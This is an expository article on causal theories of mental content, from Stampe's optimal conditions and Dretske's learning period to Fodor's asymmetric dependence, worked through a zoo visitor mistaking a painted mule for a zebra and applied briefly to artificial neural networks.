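# Causal theories of mental representation and artificial neural networks

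## What is a causal theory of representation, and why does error make trouble for it?

A causal theory of representation is an account of how thoughts and other inner states come to be about things in the world. On such a theory, a thought about zebras is about zebras because zebras cause thoughts of that kind. Dennis Stampe, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, began the modern discussion in 1977. Fred Dretske, also at Wisconsin, published a version in 1981 that drew on the mathematical theory of information. Jerry Fodor, who had criticised them both, published his own in 1987 and refined it in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the history of these theories consists largely of attempts to say which causes count, since many things besides zebras can make a person think of zebras.

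Philosophers have recently begun to apply the same theories to artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) asked whether language models meet the conditions of several accounts of representation, including causal ones.

### Vehicle and content

A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and a wish that a mosquito would go away is about the mosquito. Philosophers call this feature of mental states intentionality, from a Latin word for being directed at something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains the term as "aboutness". The term has no special connection with intending to do something.

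Suppose a visitor to a zoo looks into a pen and thinks there is a zebra in it. This thought involves an event in the visitor's brain, perhaps the firing of a particular group of neurons. The brain event is the representation, or vehicle. Its content is what it is about (zebras) or, for a whole thought, the claim that is true or false (that there is a zebra in the pen). A vehicle need not have anything in common with its content, so a brain event can represent zebras without having stripes.

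ZEBRA, in capitals, stands for the inner state, "zebra" for the English word, and zebras are the animals. Each occurrence of ZEBRA in someone's head is a tokening of it. This notation could mislead, as Rupert (1999) pointed out in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, using the example of horses. A theory meant to explain why a state is about horses cannot assume that it is, so a neutral label such as *t* would strictly be better. "ZEBRA" is only a label for the state that we would ordinarily take to be about zebras, and the theory still has to show that it is about them.

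### What kind of meaning thoughts have

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two senses of the verb "to mean". If someone's spots mean measles, then that person has measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Smoke means fire in this sense, at least in an unspoiled forest. Natural meaning cannot be false, so a patch of mist that looks like smoke does not mean fire at all. Three rings on the bell of a bus, however, mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty. Grice called this non-natural meaning. Thoughts have meaning of this second kind, since people often think things that are false.

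Thoughts also seem to differ from bus bells in where their content comes from. The bell has its meaning because bus companies and passengers agreed on it, just as people agreed on what "%" means. Such content is derived. The content of a thought seems to be underived, since a person can think about percentages before anybody has settled on a sign for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that thinking creatures appear to have evolved before systems of communication did, and that human infants seem to represent a good deal before they understand a word. If every thought needed an interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need another one, and so on without end.

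Smoke needs no interpreter, but it cannot be false as a bus bell can. The bell, however, depends on an interpreter for its meaning. A causal theorist has to explain how a thought can be false without any help from an interpreter.

The explanation must also naturalise content, which means explaining it without using any notion of meaning. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, stated this demand precisely. The theorist must complete the statement "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no word for meaning or for a state that already has content, such as a belief or an intention. Grice's account of non-natural meaning fails this test. Roughly, he held that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. This may be a good account of bells and sentences,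 but intentions are themselves about things, and Grice did not explain what makes them about those things.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can meet Fodor's demand. In *Naturalizing Content*, Paul Boghossian argued that we are unlikely to get a naturalised theory of meaning, at least from theories that start from information. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, thought that Fodor had made the demand too easy, because one can always pick out a mechanism as "the one that did the trick on that occasion", which avoids the words Fodor rules out but explains nothing.

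### The crude causal theory

Fodor rejected as certainly wrong the older view that a thought, like a picture, is about whatever it resembles. One reason is that resemblance runs in both directions. A zebra resembles its portrait as much as the portrait resembles the zebra, but the zebra does not represent the portrait. The other reason is that a representation can resemble several things equally while being about only one of them. Stampe's example was a photograph of one of two identical twins. It looks equally like both, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera.

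Causation does better on both points. A footprint does not cause the foot, and if this tiger made the prints in the mud, no other tiger made them, however similar. Causation is also as much a part of the natural world as anything is, so appealing to it would satisfy the demand for a naturalised theory.

The simplest causal theory is what Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which "X" means X because Xs cause "X"s. For example, ZEBRA means zebra because zebras cause tokenings of ZEBRA. The more careful 1987 version, quoted in *Covariance II*, is that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law of nature that all and only things with that property cause tokenings of the symbol.

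Both "all" and "only" create difficulties. Most zebras never cause a ZEBRA in anybody, so "all" looks far too strong. But Cummins explained why the theorist cannot just drop it. If the zebras that happen to cause ZEBRA fixed its content, ZEBRA might mean only zebras in zoos, or only one particular zebra. The theorist has to say that any zebra would cause ZEBRA given a fair chance, and then define a fair chance without mentioning what the person knows or infers. Fodor thought this was the deeper of the two difficulties, but the difficulty with "only", which concerns error, is the one that has shaped causal theories.

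### The painted mule

The standard example comes from Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970). A parent takes a child to the zoo, sees striped animals in a pen with the sign "Zebras", and tells the child that they are zebras. Dretske asks whether the parent knows that they are not mules cleverly disguised by the zoo authorities. He was writing about knowledge and took for granted what the parent's thought was about, but the case works just as well for content. Suppose the animal in the pen is a painted mule. The parent looks at it, and ZEBRA occurs. Any sensible description of this scene includes the parent's mistake.

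The crude theory implies that the parent is not mistaken. For the parent to be mistaken, ZEBRA has to mean zebra even when something else causes it. But according to the theory, ZEBRA means whatever causes it. Since both zebras and painted mules cause it, its content is zebra-or-painted-mule. The animal in the pen is a painted mule, so the parent's thought is true.

Fodor gave the argument in general terms. Let R be the representation, S the presence of a zebra and T the presence of a painted mule. We would like to say that R represents S, and that tokenings of R caused by T are "wild", meaning that they have the content S but are not caused by S. But R is correlated with both S and T, and better with "S or T" than with either alone. If correlation determines content, the disjunction is the best candidate for the content of R, and the tokenings caused by T are not wild. The disjunction problem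 is to explain why a state that zebras and painted mules both cause means zebra, and not zebra-or-painted-mule. Rupert observed that, on a simple causal theory, every kind of thing that ever causes the state joins its extension, the set of things to which it applies.

The puzzle arises because only what is actual can cause anything, whereas a picture can resemble a unicorn even though there are none. If a thought gets its truth condition from its cause, then the condition is met whenever the thought is caused, and the thought is true. Causation was attractive because it ties thoughts to what is actually there, but that same tie makes it hard to understand how a thought could be false.

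A natural reply is that painted mules do not reliably cause ZEBRA. Cummins gave two answers in *Covariance II*. First, one can always describe the situation in enough detail (this mule, this paint, this distance, this light) to make the connection reliable. Second, some errors are perfectly regular, as when a person mistakes every shrew for a mouse.

Another solution, which Dretske proposed in 1981, is that a symbol's content is fixed while a person is learning it, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause it. A painted mule that caused ZEBRA after the lessons would then cause a false thought. Fodor replied that no principled line separates learning a symbol from using it. His main objection was that a causal connection covers what would cause the symbol as well as what does. A painted mule would have caused ZEBRA during the lessons too, so the pupil was learning to respond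 to zebras-or-painted-mules from the start, even if no painted mule ever appeared. Adding that the teacher would have corrected the pupil doesn't help, because this makes the content of ZEBRA depend on the teacher's intentions, which already have content.

Fodor still thought that some kind of causal theory was the best hope for a science of the mind that takes beliefs and desires seriously. But such a theory needs a principle that distinguishes the causes that fix a representation's content from those that don't.

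### Four kinds of unwanted cause

Painted mules are one sort of cause among several that such a principle must exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the examples into four groups, and although the original papers do not arrange them in this way, together they make a convenient test for any causal theory. With zebras in place of the encyclopedia's dogs, the unwanted causes of ZEBRA are:

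1. look-alikes, such as painted mules, stuffed zebras, or a pale horse behind a fence at dusk;
2. direct interference with the brain, by a dose of LSD, a microelectrode, a tumour or a random fluctuation in the neurons;
3. questions or thoughts about the thing, as when somebody asks "Which African animal has black and white stripes?" and the listener thinks of zebras with none in sight;
4. intermediate stages of the causal chain, such as the light that a zebra reflects, the image on the retina and the signals in the optic nerve.

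These causes do not all raise the same difficulty. Look-alikes lead to mistakes, and interference can lead to hallucinations, so a good theory of error might deal with both. But a person who thinks of zebras in answer to a question has made no mistake. The abstract of *Robustness without asymmetry*, a critique of Fodor's theory, credits him with seeing that the disjunction problem is therefore wider than the problem of error. A state keeps its content even though it has a great variety of causes, many of which involve no error. Fodor called this the robustness of meaning. Error-free causes other than the thing represented may even be the majority. As an illustration, Rupert supposed that horses might cause only 5 per cent of his own tokenings of HORSE, and that other thoughts and other people's talk might cause most of the rest.

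Intermediate stages are a problem for a different reason. A retinal image is present every time the visitor sees a zebra, even when nothing has gone wrong, so excluding fog, drugs and painted mules does not exclude the image.

Stampe's answer, part of his theory of "fidelity conditions", was to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Fodor's was to count only the causal law on which the other laws depend. Other philosophers have appealed to biological function. None of these proposals has won general agreement, and critics often suspect that the principle for sorting causes presupposes the meaning it is supposed to help explain.

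### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program made up of many simple, connected units. A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and, usually after one more simple operation, passes a number on. Activations are the numbers that the units produce, and they change with the input. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations among the activations rather than the weights, which store what the network has learned. That choice suits a causal theory because an activation, like the firing of a neuron, is an event that something triggers.

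The weights come from training. Developers give the network an example, compare its output with the output they want, and use a procedure called gradient descent to shift the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. They repeat this many times. When the network is used after training, the weights usually stay fixed and only the activations vary. In an image-recognition network, the input is an array of numbers recording each pixel's colour and brightness, and the output may be a label such as "zebra".

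A language model takes in a series of text tokens, which are words or pieces of words (and have nothing to do with tokenings). It converts each text token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers revise these lists, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier text tokens, so the numbers for "sat" in "The cat sat on the" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. From the last list, the model computes a probability for every possible next text token, presumably a high one for "mat". To write a longer passage, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training consists mostly of predicting the next token in text that people have already written. In a later stage called fine-tuning, human or AI raters judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, nothing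 in this procedure directly rewards a model for representing the world. It rewards plausible or pleasing text, and a model may or may not come to represent the world as a means of producing it.

The unwanted causes all have counterparts in these systems. A photograph of a painted mule may produce the same activations as a photograph of a zebra. Researchers can also change activations directly, as a surgeon might interfere with a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such edits in a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. For a network that sorts photographs, the pixels are an intermediate stage between the animal and the activation. The case is stranger for a model whose only input is text, because sentences about zebras are both the counterpart to the question at the zoo and the last stage of any causal chain from a zebra to the model.

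## How does Stampe's appeal to optimal conditions fix what a state represents?

Stampe set out his theory in *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation* (1977). Despite the title, he meant it to cover all kinds of representation, from photographs and tree rings to sentences and beliefs, and he treated reference in language as a special case.

### The twins and the tree

Stampe's example is a photograph of one of two identical twins, here called Judy and Trudy. The photograph is a picture of Judy because she, and not her sister, played the right role in producing it. Resemblance doesn't make it a picture of her, since the photograph may be so bad that it hardly looks like her.

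What we can learn from the photograph doesn't settle what it represents either. Anyone who knows that Judy and Trudy are identical twins can learn from Judy's photograph what Trudy looks like. Fodor gave a similar example, a portrait of Mao from which we can learn that Mao's double is bald. Stampe's own example was a photocopier. We can learn from each copy what is on the others, but each copy represents only the original.

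The actual cause determines whom the photograph is of, but not how it shows her. Stampe therefore distinguished the object of a representation from what the representation expresses about it. The object is whatever in fact causes the representation, such as the temperature or the age of a tree. The representation might express that the temperature is 70 degrees or that the tree is twelve years old.

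The object of a representation does not determine what would make it true, as an example that Fodor used against an earlier paper of Stampe's shows. Suppose someone says "Tom is Armenian" when Tom is Swiss. The object is Tom's nationality, but "Tom is Dutch" and "Tom is Norwegian" have the same object, even though different facts would make them true. Tom's being Armenian cannot have caused the sentence either, since he isn't Armenian.

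The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describe Stampe's causal relation as one between individuals. That suits Judy and her photograph. For what a representation expresses, however, Stampe had to ask what would have caused it if the process that produced it had gone well. He called the circumstances in which it goes well fidelity conditions. With "optimal conditions" for his term, the account becomes a formula:

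> R represents that *s* if and only if, under optimal conditions, *s* and nothing else would cause R.

Stampe himself wrote, more cautiously, that if certain conditions characterise the process, then the state of affairs that R represents as being the case would cause R. This is only a necessary condition on what R represents. To make it sufficient, we must add that nothing else would cause R in those conditions. Stampe needed something like this addition, because he held that representations have their objects "by virtue of" a causal relation. But he offered the theory as a hypothesis about what representation consists in, not as a definition of the word.

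Later summaries differ on whether theories of this type define what a state represents. Cummins (1989) writes them as definitions in *Mental Representation and Meaning* and the chapters that follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only a one-way conditional: if conditions are normal, then *n* rings mean that the tree was *n* years old when it died. This does not specify what the rings mean when conditions are not normal.

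Tree rings illustrate the formula. Trees normally add one ring a year. Suppose that a tree grew for twelve years, then had a year too harsh for growth, and died at thirteen with twelve rings. The object of the representation is the tree's age. Under optimal conditions, which exclude such harsh years, only an age of twelve would produce twelve rings. The rings therefore represent the tree as twelve years old, which is wrong by a year. The crude causal theory cannot count this as a mistake, because on that theory the rings would mean twelve good years, or twelve good years and a bad one.

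The mental state ZEBRA means zebra if only zebras would cause it in optimal conditions. If a painted mule at the zoo causes ZEBRA, the resulting thought is false, provided that no painted mule would cause ZEBRA in those conditions. Good light alone does not guarantee this, since the paint might still deceive a visitor. The optimal conditions may also have to include a closer look, or a check of whether the stripes wash off.

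A barometer is a harder case. We would ordinarily say that a low reading means a storm is coming, but the storm doesn't cause the reading; an area of low pressure causes both. On Stampe's formula, the reading can represent only the air pressure, and people infer the storm from it. This agrees with what he said about photocopies, since the reading and the storm are related like two copies of one original.

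A theorist who wants the barometer to represent the storm itself needs a looser relation than causation, such as the information relation in Dretske's 1981 theory. On that theory, a signal carries the information that something is so if, given the signal, the probability of its being so is 1. Neither has to cause the other. Two people watching the same live broadcast at home receive information about each other's screens, because one transmitter feeds both. But information can run in both directions. As Fodor pointed out, one can learn about the barometer from the weather, and the weather surely doesn't represent the barometer.

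### What a column of mercury is for

How well the formula works depends on which conditions are listed as optimal. For tree rings, Stampe's list excluded drought, and he mentioned that an army of borers might also produce rings. For utterances, the conditions include that the speaker knows the language and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An account of sentences can use such conditions if thoughts get their content in some other way, but they would make an account of thoughts circular.

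Fodor asked what justifies counting the seasons as the cause of a tree's rings and drought as a disturbance. He gave the example of a coin in his pocket. Its diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays the same, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays the same. There seems to be no reason to say that the coin represents one of these temperatures and that the other is a background condition.

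The case of a column of mercury in a glass tube seems similar to that of the coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the column's height depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, so people can use it to measure either. If the instrument is a thermometer, the height represents temperature, and steady pressure is one of the optimal conditions. If it is a pressure gauge, the height represents pressure, and steady temperature is one of the optimal conditions. The two instruments work by the same physics and differ only in their function.

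Stampe recognized that his theory might need a notion of function. He doubted that it could explain much about living things or language if "normal" meant only "usual", and suggested that in those cases fidelity conditions are "conditions of well functioning, of a functional system". He meant the function of the device that produces the representations, not of the representations themselves. He later objected to classifications that separate causal theories from functional ones, because his own theory was both.

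Fodor agreed that function determines what a state represents, and concluded that tree rings have no content of their own. He argued that marks left by borers may not even be rings. Similarly, the wind might trace what looks like a sentence in desert sand, but it would not be a sentence, because nobody wrote it. If tree rings were Nature's calendar, we could distinguish a correct ring, a careless one and a mark that merely looks like a ring. But tree rings do not have the purpose of recording age, so on Fodor's view they represent the tree's age only because people take an interest in it.

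This creates a difficulty for thoughts, which need a function that nobody gave them. A thermometer has its function because somebody intended it to measure temperature, but intentions already have content, so they can't explain where content comes from.

### Dretske's learning period

In 1981, Dretske proposed a different way to pick out the privileged circumstances, by when they occur. He held that a concept gets its content during learning. The teacher makes sure that the signals are strong enough to carry the right information, so the child sees zebras close up and in daylight. The child's brain develops a structure that responds selectively to the information that something is a zebra. The same signals also carry the information that it is a mammal, but only because they carry the information that it is a zebra. Dretske took the content to be the most specific piece of information, in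 which the others are nested.

Fodor called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". One of his objections was that learning has no clear end. This vagueness matters because the end of learning has to separate true thoughts from false ones. Dretske could stipulate that only a period that produces a perfect indicator of zebras counts as learning. But then, as Cummins observed in his chapter on Dretske, there may never have been a learning period.

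His other objection was that a painted mule would also have caused ZEBRA during the lessons if one had been there. Dretske could not dismiss this as a mere possibility, because his own theory relies on possibilities of the same kind. He discussed a person who learns the concept of water entirely from XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks just like water, on a planet that also has H₂O. He held that this person's concept covers both liquids, because H₂O would have produced the same response even though it had no part in the lessons. By the same reasoning, ZEBRA covers painted mules.

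Appealing to the teacher's corrections relies on the teacher's intentions, and the theory has not explained how the teacher can think about zebras as distinct from painted mules. Even if it had, the appeal would cover only learned concepts, so an innate representation could never be false.

In 1988 Dretske gave function a larger role. A state acquires the function of indicating something in the environment when it reliably responds to that thing and, for that reason, comes to control appropriate behaviour. This could happen in an animal without anyone teaching it.

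### Selection instead of a teacher

Natural selection also produces functions, without anyone intending them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbits freeze. These rabbits escape more often and leave more offspring, until most rabbits have the neurons. The neurons then plausibly have the function of registering dogs, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood. Optimal conditions would be those in which such a mechanism does what it was selected for doing.

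In 1984 Fodor preferred this version of the theory, holding that mental representations get their content from the natural purpose of the mechanisms that produce them. He later became one of its best-known critics. Whether biological function can rescue Stampe's formula depends on how well it answers the main objections to optimal conditions.

### Do the right conditions depend on what the state means?

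Cummins developed the charge of circularity with an imaginary machine called LOCKE, named after John Locke, in whose work he found an early causal theory. When LOCKE's television camera faces something, the machine punches a pattern of holes in a card and compares the card with a stack of master cards. If a master card matches, the machine displays the word on its back. On the simplest theory, a pattern represents zebras if it occurs when, only when and because LOCKE faces a zebra.

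A single mistake would refute that, so the theorist adds "if LOCKE were functioning properly". But many mistakes are not malfunctions. People who look into an Ames room, which is built with corners that are not square, misjudge the heights of things in opposite corners. Their visual systems are working normally, but by a method that gives correct results only in rooms with square corners. The theorist therefore has to require ideal circumstances too, and so returns to something very close to Stampe's formula.

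The ideal circumstances for recognising zebras include suitable light and distance, which we can describe without mentioning content. But on the computational theories of perception that Cummins had in mind, a system identifies what is in front of it by combining the signals it receives with a great deal of stored knowledge. LOCKE needs information about mules and paint to tell zebras from painted mules, and if that information is false, even ideal lighting will not help. So the ideal circumstances include representations with the right content, and content is what the theory set out to explain.

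The wet sponge raises the same problem. We put it on the list only because we already took ZEBRA to mean zebra. Someone who took ZEBRA to mean "striped, horse-like animal" would leave the sponge out, and the formula would support that reading just as well.

One could define optimal conditions without listing them, as whatever conditions make zebras, and only zebras, cause ZEBRA. Cummins allowed that this may be formally correct, but it explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that conditions are optimal when the system identifies zebras correctly.

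Simple properties allow a better answer. Fodor later claimed that we can specify, without mentioning meaning or purpose, the circumstances in which red things cause "red". This is plausible, because detecting red may take little more than suitable light and a working eye. To extend this answer to zebras, we would have to build the concept ZEBRA out of simple features that together guarantee that something is a zebra. Cummins remarked that philosophers have been attempting such reductions since Descartes, with a dismal record.

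Biological function offers a way out of the circle, because a historian of evolution could describe the conditions in which a mechanism helped animals to survive without saying what any of its states mean. But this history may give the wrong content. Suppose that lions inherited a state that zebras cause and that starts a chase. A plaster zebra might cause it too, but defenders of biological function, such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, can exclude plaster zebras because catching them provided no food and so does not explain why the mechanism survived. A painted mule, however, is as good to eat as a zebra, so the history seems to support the content "large edible animal" at least as well as "zebra". The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Agar with a similar rejoinder about rabbits and their predators.

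Natural selection may have shaped the visual system, but it can hardly have produced a separate mechanism for every concept, since we would then have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. The reply from biological function is therefore more convincing for a rabbit's alarm than for a zoo visitor's concept ZEBRA, which probably depends on learning.

### Good light and bad light

Suppose we have found the optimal conditions, and ZEBRA means zebra in good light. Fodor asked why it should still mean zebra in bad light. At dusk, both zebras and pale horses behind a fence cause it. Perhaps it means zebra at noon and zebra-or-pale-horse at dusk, in which case someone who applies it to a pale horse at dusk makes no mistake.

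The objection is most effective against the one-way conditional. If we know only that twelve rings mean twelve years under normal conditions, we can't infer anything about rings that formed in a drought. Stampe's formula does better when read as a biconditional, because what a state represents then depends on what *would* cause it under optimal conditions, whether or not the actual conditions are optimal. Cummins made a similar point about LOCKE, arguing that its pattern could represent zebras even if the machine had never recognised a zebra correctly.

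But someone could put dusk into the formula in place of noon and get a different content, so the theorist has to say why noon is privileged. Function helps here. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. It keeps that function when somebody fills the tank with water, so it then misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. Similarly, a mechanism whose function is to detect zebras keeps that function at dusk, when it performs badly. Fodor accepted this answer in 1984, and it seems right, as long as we have some independent reason to think that detecting zebras is the function.

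A variation on the objection is that ZEBRA might mean zebra-in-good-light, since good light is also needed for it to occur. Millikan's theory can separate what a state represents from the conditions in which it does so. Her example is the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to flowers. The dance leads to food only if there are flowers in the direction it indicates, there are no predators there, and the wind is not too strong. Millikan argues that the dance means flowers, and not an absence of predators, because the flowers explain what it contributes to the bees' survival, while the other conditions merely allow it to make that contribution. Cummins made a comparison with a pendulum. We can work out how a pendulum would swing without friction and then add the effect of friction, but the question of how it would swing without a length has no answer.

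### Intermediate causes

Optimal conditions exclude fog and hallucinogens, but they don't exclude the retinal image. They also don't exclude a question about striped African animals that makes somebody think of zebras, since hearing a question isn't abnormal. If we stipulate that conditions are optimal only when nobody is asking about zebras, we again seem to be choosing the conditions to suit the meaning.

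It is reasonable to reply that a state's function is to represent zebras rather than images on the retina, since only zebras matter to the animal's survival. But the history of selection often fits both interpretations. Cummins discussed Dretske's example of a marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria that follow it northwards swim away from the surface, where there is too much oxygen for them. Southern bacteria follow it southwards. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up to the surface and dies.

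Either of two functions would explain why the magnets survived. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, the bacterium has misrepresented where that water is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they are working perfectly, but the bacterium is in an ocean where following the field doesn't lead to oxygen-free water.

Dretske accepted that such a simple organism may represent only the field. He imagined a more complex one that also has a temperature sensor, with an internal device that changes its course in response to either the sensor or the magnets. Oxygen-free water is present every time the device responds correctly, but the field and the temperature are each sometimes absent. One could still say that the device represents field-or-temperature. But if the organism can learn to use new signals, the list of signals keeps changing and only the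 water stays the same.

Cummins agreed that this was progress, but thought that function had nothing to do with it. Dretske had excluded the magnetic field because the device would not vary with it alone, even under optimal conditions. So his argument relies on the same notion of optimal conditions that function was supposed to clarify. The example is also awkward for Stampe, because oxygen-free water does not cause the magnets to turn, just as a storm does not cause a barometer to fall.

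### Must an ideal system be infallible?

If a state represents whatever would cause it under optimal conditions, it cannot be false under those conditions. Fodor noted that, for beliefs, this comes close to verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in the best circumstances for finding out. He was willing to accept this, arguing that any naturalistic theory of content has to allow for some circumstances in which beliefs must be true. He added that a belief formed in such circumstances could still be true because it corresponds to the world. Stampe returned to the subject in *Verificationism and a causal account of meaning* (1986).

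Cummins thought that the required idealization was impossible. A system with limited time and memory has to take shortcuts. For example, a visual system may work on the assumption that objects are rigid, which is usually true but sometimes false. A system with unlimited time and memory would need no shortcuts, but it would be a different system. Ignoring friction doesn't change the relation between a pendulum's length and its swing, but there may be no fact about how a human visual system would respond if it never made mistakes.

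A defender of Stampe could idealise the environment rather than the system, and say that conditions are optimal when objects are rigid and rooms are square. That might work for a few basic features of vision. In general, though, it requires listing the circumstances in which the system's assumptions are true. Assumptions have content, so this account of optimal conditions presupposes what it is meant to explain.

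Millikan's theory avoids this difficulty because it does not require the honeybees to be reliable, even under ideal conditions. The dance only has to have led to flowers often enough to explain why bees still dance. But on her theory the dance means flowers because flowers make the other bees' response successful, whether or not flowers caused the dance. Her theory therefore gives up Stampe's central idea, that a state represents what would cause it. A theory closer to Stampe's starts from the mechanisms that produce representations. In a review also titled *A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez calls Neander's 2017 book of that name the first full-length defence of this approach.

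## How does Fodor's asymmetric dependence work?

In 1984 Fodor still hoped that the natural purpose of a mechanism would settle what its states represent. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he instead explained what they represent by how causal laws depend on one another, without appealing to purposes or good conditions. Zebras and painted mules both cause ZEBRA, but painted mules cause it only because zebras do, whereas zebras would cause it even if painted mules did not. On Fodor's theory, this one-way dependence is what makes ZEBRA mean zebra. He revised the theory in "A Theory of Content", the title essay of his 1990 book.

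### Why mistakes come second

Fodor started with a person who mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". If "horse" meant something else, the same mistake would have led the person to say a different word. But "horse" could still mean horse even if nobody ever called a cow a horse. So mistaken uses of the word depend on correct uses, but not vice versa.

This explanation relies on what the word means and what the person takes the cow to be, and a naturalised theory cannot use either notion. Fodor therefore restated the point in causal terms. Cows cause people to say "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still cause people to say it even if cows did not. The restatement does not mention meaning, but many critics suspect that the dependence exists only because of what "horse" means.

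Fodor illustrated asymmetric dependence with a cow mistaken for a horse. His argument applies in the same way to a painted mule in a zebra pen that is mistaken for a zebra. Dretske's disguised mules come from a debate about knowledge, in which Stine (1976) wrote of "a mule painted to look like a zebra" and held that a visitor to a reputable zoo does know that the animal is a zebra.

### The zebra and the painted mule

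Consider the parent at the zoo in three situations.

In the first situation, the actual one, both zebras and painted mules cause ZEBRA in the parent. The crude causal theory covers only this situation, so it implies that ZEBRA means zebra-or-painted-mule.

In the second situation, zebras do not cause ZEBRA. Perhaps the sight of a zebra produces a different state in the parent, such as the one that antelopes actually produce. A painted mule affects the parent only by looking like a zebra, so it would produce this other state too. The law connecting painted mules to ZEBRA therefore fails when the law connecting zebras to ZEBRA does.

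In the third situation, painted mules do not cause ZEBRA. Perhaps the parent has learned to look at the ears, which are longer on a mule. Zebras still cause ZEBRA because their ears are the right length, so the mule law fails while the zebra law holds.

| Situation | Do zebras cause ZEBRA? | Do painted mules cause ZEBRA? |
|---|---|---|
| Things as they are | Yes | Yes |
| The zebra law fails | No | No |
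| The mule law fails | Yes | No |

The mule law therefore depends on the zebra law, but not the other way round. So ZEBRA means zebra, and the parent who applies it to a painted mule has a false thought.

The account must still exclude the disjunctive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for dogs and foxes by treating "dogs or foxes cause the state" as a further law, and the same reasoning works here. If zebras stop causing ZEBRA, the law that zebras or painted mules cause it fails too. But the disjunctive law can also fail because painted mules stop causing ZEBRA, and then the zebra law survives. The disjunctive law therefore depends on the zebra law, but not the other way around, which makes zebra the content. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Fodor gave one explanation in 1987 and another in 1990, and both differ from this one.

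### The conditions of 1990

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, collects the conditions from Fodor's 1990 essay. "X" stands for a symbol in what Fodor called the language of thought, an inner code in which he believed people think. The symbol "X" means X if:

1. "Xs cause 'X's" is a law;
2. some Xs actually cause "X"s;
3. for every Y other than X, if Ys *qua* Ys actually cause "X"s, then their doing so asymmetrically depends on Xs causing "X"s;
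4. some things that are not Xs actually cause "X"s.

The first three conditions appear together in Fodor's essay, and the fourth comes from other passages in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version omits the second and fourth and adds that the dependence in the third must hold at a single time, which Fodor also accepted.

For ZEBRA, the conditions require a law that zebras cause ZEBRA, at least one zebra that has caused it, and at least one other thing that has caused it. Anything other than a zebra that causes ZEBRA must do so only because zebras do.

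### Laws about properties

Fodor's laws connect properties, whereas Stampe began with individual causes. Mariano reads the first condition as requiring a lawful connection between the property of being a zebra and the property of causing ZEBRA.

As a result, content belongs to a type of state, and each tokening of that type inherits it. In Uslu's example (*Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, 2024), a tokening represents a cat, whatever caused it, as long as things other than cats would not cause tokenings of that type if cats did not. So we do not have to trace what caused the parent's thought on this occasion to find out what it is about.

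The third condition needs the Latin word *qua* ("as") because one animal has many properties. The animal in the pen is a painted mule, but it also belongs to the city and is perhaps the oldest animal in the zoo. It doesn't cause ZEBRA in virtue of being the oldest, so it doesn't matter to the theory whether there is a law about oldest animals. The theory therefore needs a way to tell which of a thing's properties make it cause the symbol. *Double Disjunctivitis* objects that Fodor used *qua* too freely for its meaning to be clear, and *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* (2012) argues that this part of the theory has a difficulty separate from those of asymmetric dependence.

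A law about zebras and ZEBRA must also allow exceptions. A zebra behind the visitor's back or in the dark does not cause ZEBRA in the visitor. Fodor thought that the laws of psychology, like those of every science except basic physics, hold only if other things are equal, so he need not claim that every zebra causes ZEBRA. But this does not fully answer Cummins's question about what gives a zebra a fair chance to cause ZEBRA, because it does not specify which other things must be equal.

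The first condition may also fail for properties that don't figure in any law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor argued in 1986 that people can represent such properties, for example being a crumpled shirt. Crumpled shirts obey the laws of nature, but no law applies to them because they are crumpled shirts. If so, it's hard to see how there could be a law that crumpled shirts cause CRUMPLED SHIRT, as the first condition requires. Fodor could reply that the theory covers only primitive symbols, those not made up of other symbols, and that CRUMPLED SHIRT gets its content from CRUMPLED and SHIRT. But SHIRT may raise the same difficulty, since no obvious law applies to shirts as such either.

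### Other things equal

Ned Block, a philosopher then at MIT, raised an objection that led Fodor to say more precisely what the dependence is. Block pointed out that the sound or written shape "cow" might have meant tree. Trees would then cause people to produce it, and cows would not. This seems to contradict Fodor's claim that nothing else would cause "cow" if cows didn't.

Fodor replied that Block had removed the connection between cows and "cow" and had separately added one between trees and "cow". The test permits only the first change. When Fodor said that the other laws would fail if the cow law failed, he meant that they would fail if everything else stayed the same.

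He also put the requirement in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The more similar a world is to ours, the nearer it is. For zebras, there must be worlds in which only zebras cause ZEBRA, and these must be nearer to ours than any in which other things cause ZEBRA and zebras don't. The theory thus allows for worlds in which painted mules cause ZEBRA and zebras don't, as long as those worlds are relatively remote.

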